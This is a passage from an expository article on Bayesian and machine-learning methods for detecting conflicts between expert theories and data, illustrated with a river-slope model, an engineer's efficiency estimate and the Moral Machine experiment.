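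In one of their examples, the prior puts a success rate at around 0.2, with the weight of 25 observations, and then nine of ten trials succeed. Under the prior, a result at least this unlikely has a probability of 0.0001. Bayes' rule would combine the prior and the trials into an estimate of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and nobody could tell from those two numbers that the trials had conflicted with the prior.

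For the river's slope, the check divides the gap by the combined uncertainty of theory and data:

$$z=\frac{|\hat\theta-\theta_0|}{\sqrt{\text{prior variance}+\text{standard error}^2}}$$

With λ = 400, the prior's standard deviation is 0.025, so *z* is 0.2/0.056, or 3.6. A value that large would occur by chance in about one in 3,000 datasets. At λ = 100 *z* is 2.8, and at λ = 1600 it is 3.9. The check therefore gives a stronger warning as λ grows, while the gap between the fitted model and the theory shrinks.

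However, the check tests the expert's confidence as well as the theory. If the expert had said the slope could easily be off by 0.2, *z* would be about 1 and there would be no conflict. If a modeller instead set λ = 400 for convenience, any conflict may be with a level of confidence that no expert claimed.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that the theory is right. If the true slope were 0.9, a test with the usual 5% threshold would detect the conflict in only about 42% of datasets like this one. Software may still report such a pass firmly. In a clinical trial example from *bayprior* (2026), a package for checking expert priors, 18 of 40 patients responded to treatment. The package gave a p-value of 0.50, about as surprising as a coin landing heads, and reported no evidence of conflict.

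In a model with many parameters, it helps to know which prior belief conflicts with the data. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, compare how far the posterior moves from the prior with the movement expected under the prior. An analyst can apply the test to one quantity at a time or to separate layers of a prior. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) extends conflict checks to models that researchers can simulate but for which they can't write a formula for the probability of the data. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) covers models that combine several sources of evidence. It notes that tests are more trustworthy when the data used to make a prediction are separate from the data used to check it, but that keeping them separate can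 take a lot of computing.

### Limit which data can influence which part

A faulty part of a model sometimes spoils a sound estimate. Suppose an engineer with O'Hagan's machine measures its efficiency, β, on a test bench at low effort, where friction hardly matters. The test gives the correct value, 0.65, with a standard error of 0.03. The engineer also has 91 observations from normal use, which give 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012 when analysed with the theory that leaves out friction. An ordinary Bayesian analysis combines the two estimates into 0.582, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The combined estimate is six standard deviations from the true value because the faulty part of the analysis had more data.

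"Cutting feedback" prevents this. The analyst divides the model into modules and lets only the trusted one determine the parameter they share. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) gives the general form, which for the machine is

$$p_{\text{cut}} = p(\beta \mid \text{bench data})\times p(\text{friction} \mid \beta,\ \text{field data})$$

The estimate of β stays at 0.65, and its uncertainty carries over into the estimate of friction. The engineer can also compare 0.65 with the field estimate of 0.571. They differ by 2.4 standard errors, a conflict that was not visible in the combined estimate of 0.582.

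A complete cut discards whatever the suspect data could have contributed. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) instead reduces their influence by an adjustable amount. If the field data keep a tenth of their usual weight, the estimate of β is about 0.62. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) explains that this can help when the trusted module has little data of its own, because a small bias may be worth accepting to reduce noise.

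These methods require the analyst to know which module to trust. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate* assumes someone has already sorted the modules into sound and faulty ones, and *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) also begins with one trusted module and one suspect one. According to *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022), either module can take the leading role, and in the simplest case the wrong choice would leave the engineer's bench data out of the analysis.

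A cut can even hide evidence that a theory is wrong. A hydrologist who trusts a theory more than a river gauge could cut the gauge's influence and never see that the two conflict. It is safer to run the analysis with and without the cut and report any parameter that changes. This is possible even if another team holds the trusted data and can't share them, because *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) offers a way to compute the cut without those data.

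### Use a flexible model to criticise a simple theory

Researchers usually improve a theory by looking at its largest errors, but in a big dataset many of those are noise. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes comparing the theory's predictions with those of a flexible model instead of with the data. The method's name comes from the idea that a theory should be penalised only for missing what somebody could have predicted.

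Let *f* be the true pattern, *g* the theory, and *y* = *f* + noise the data. On average,

$$(y-g)^2=(f-g)^2+\text{noise variance}$$

A network's prediction, *f̂*, has no measurement noise added to it, but it has errors of its own:

$$(\hat f-g)^2=(f-g)^2+2(f-g)(\hat f-f)+(\hat f-f)^2$$

Once the network has enough data, the last two terms of the difference between *f̂* and *g* add up to less than the noise variance, and the difference becomes the better guide to where the theory fails. The middle term matters because if the network makes the same mistake as the theory, *f̂* equals *g* and the difference disappears. The network therefore has to learn without the theory.

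Agrawal and colleagues applied this to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. They used 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their theory gave each type of person or animal a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted a penalty for making the car swerve or for crossing illegally. A neural network received the same information without those assumptions. The theory predicted people's decisions better when there was little data, but the network did better when there was a lot.

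The theory's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma where a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The data recorded 99.4% of 649 participants choosing to kill the people, while the theory predicted 12% and the network 17%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was between 11% and 26%, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the 99.4% result as noise and did not change the theory.

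The largest differences between the theory and the network were more useful. They involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one case, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would choose an option that only 30% chose, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added two principles, one putting people before animals and one favouring the young over the old. After four rounds of such changes, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's, and a person could still read every part of it.

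Agrawal and colleagues then ran three new experiments and registered their predictions in advance. One prediction was that people value criminals less than other humans when the alternative is a dog, and all 18 comparisons supported it. Another was that people are more forgiving of children who cross illegally on their own than of children who do so with an adult. Three of the four expected differences appeared, as did one of eight that they had not expected. The third prediction was about how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, and all eight comparisons supported it. The new data could have contradicted the predictions drawn from the network, and few methods in this field have had such a strong test.

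The method can also discard a discovery. With 649 participants, sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance differences between people can't turn 17% into 99.4%. A recording fault is the most likely explanation, but someone should find the fault, because a real, isolated anomaly would look the same and the network would smooth it away.

Finding patterns in the differences takes human effort, which is one reason the method hasn't spread. Binz, Rmus and colleagues automated this search in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), using an experiment in which people choose between two products based on four experts' ratings. The flexible model was Centaur, which was trained on many psychology experiments, but not on these participants. A language model received the theory's code and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the theory did, then rewrote the code.

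Five rounds improved the predictions for every participant. The final theories averaged 80.7 on a score where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The best of the 30 scored 71.7, but that score is optimistic because the theory was picked using the same data. Many of the rewritten theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which blends two strategies that psychologists had already described. The language model may have reproduced this idea from its training data rather than discovered it. If so, the program could fill gaps in a theory but would be less likely to produce one that contradicts a belief shared across the literature.

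### A review routine

A team can still ignore the conflicts these methods find. The table sets out a routine for a team with an anchored model, using the river example. The routine as a whole is a proposal, although evidence supports some of its steps.

| Step | In the river example | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw data | Store gauge readings before any filter removes or corrects them | Proposed, with support from the ozone case |
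| Record what would count against the theory | "A slope below 0.9 two years running" | Tested for follow-up experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, proposed here |
| Search for conflicts | Train a comparison model, vary λ and run a conflict check | Tested on simulated and real data |
| Rank the conflicts | Put the largest and most repeatable first | Proposed, on the basis of probability theory |
| Send them to outsiders | Ask a hydrologist who didn't write the theory | Proposed |
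| Collect a deciding observation | Pour dye into the ground and look for it in the next valley | Proposed as a routine, though new measurements settled the ozone case |
| Log the outcome | Record the explanation, who checked it and how | Proposed |

Keeping raw data matters because filters are often based on the theory in dispute. Box mentions a similar worry about statistical methods that automatically give less weight to odd observations, which may be clues to something new.

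Writing down the criterion first stops a team from deciding afterwards that a conflict doesn't count. It also lets the team calculate how often the criterion will give the wrong answer. In the river example, a year of data gives a standard error of about 0.07. The estimated slope will fall below 0.9 two years running 0.6% of the time if the theory is right, and about 85% of the time if the true slope is 0.8.

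The team can also decide in advance how to respond to a conflict. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes how analysts can prepare a series of progressively weaker priors before seeing the data, then move through them until the conflict goes away. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against a careless version, in which a modeller keeps adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. This would remove the warnings without showing whether the expert was wrong.

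Ranking is necessary because some alarms will be false. A team that checks 50 sound rules at a 1% false-alarm rate will get one false alarm every two rounds on average. If it acts only on conflicts that recur in fresh data, that falls to about one in 200 rounds. But it will also miss more real faults, because a test that catches a fault 80% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time. Repetition also does not filter out errors from a faulty gauge, which will produce the same conflict every year.

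### Experts who explain conflicts away

An expert can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a conflict between theory and data, and the reason is often right. When ozone readings fell, NASA's team sensibly suspected its instrument first. But someone needs to check these explanations, and a log of explanations and checks helps the team notice when nobody has. If the log records that a hydrologist has blamed a gauge for twelve conflicts and that someone has inspected it once, the team knows to inspect it again.

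Evans and Moshonov argue that people who use an analysis should know when its prior conflicts with the data, even if the prior expresses an expert's sincere beliefs. They are responding to the view, which they report some statisticians hold, that such a prior needs no check because a conflict wouldn't necessarily lead the expert to give it up. Their argument also applies to a theory built into a flood forecast, because the people who live by the river didn't choose the theory.

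Outside reviewers have less reason to defend a theory, but they may know less about the subject. In the pneumonia project, for example, doctors recognised that intensive care explained the low death rate of asthma patients. So the theory's author should explain each conflict, and someone else should decide whether the explanation needs testing. When the team asks reviewers to choose between predictions, it could also hide which one came from the theory.

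All this takes time and money. For a river model, computing is probably the smaller expense, because an afternoon of extra training costs less than a dye test. For a large AI system, training may be too expensive to repeat, so the team may have to try the comparison on smaller models and hope the result carries over.

### Where there are no data

No method can expose an error in conditions that nobody has observed. Suppose the river's records contain no week with a surplus above 5 cm, and the theory is badly wrong for such weeks. A comparison network will still make predictions for them, but those predictions depend on the network's design, so a difference from the theory is not evidence that the theory is wrong. The misfit curve for those weeks is flat at zero because there are no observations to compare with the theory. A perfect theory would give nearly the same curve. A conflict check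 would also find nothing, because the standard error has no limit without data.

"No conflict" can therefore mean that many observations agreed with the theory or that none tested it. A team should print the number of relevant observations beside every result, and write "untested" where that number is zero. The hydrologist would then know to install a gauge that can survive a flood, or to look for similar catchments that have already flooded.
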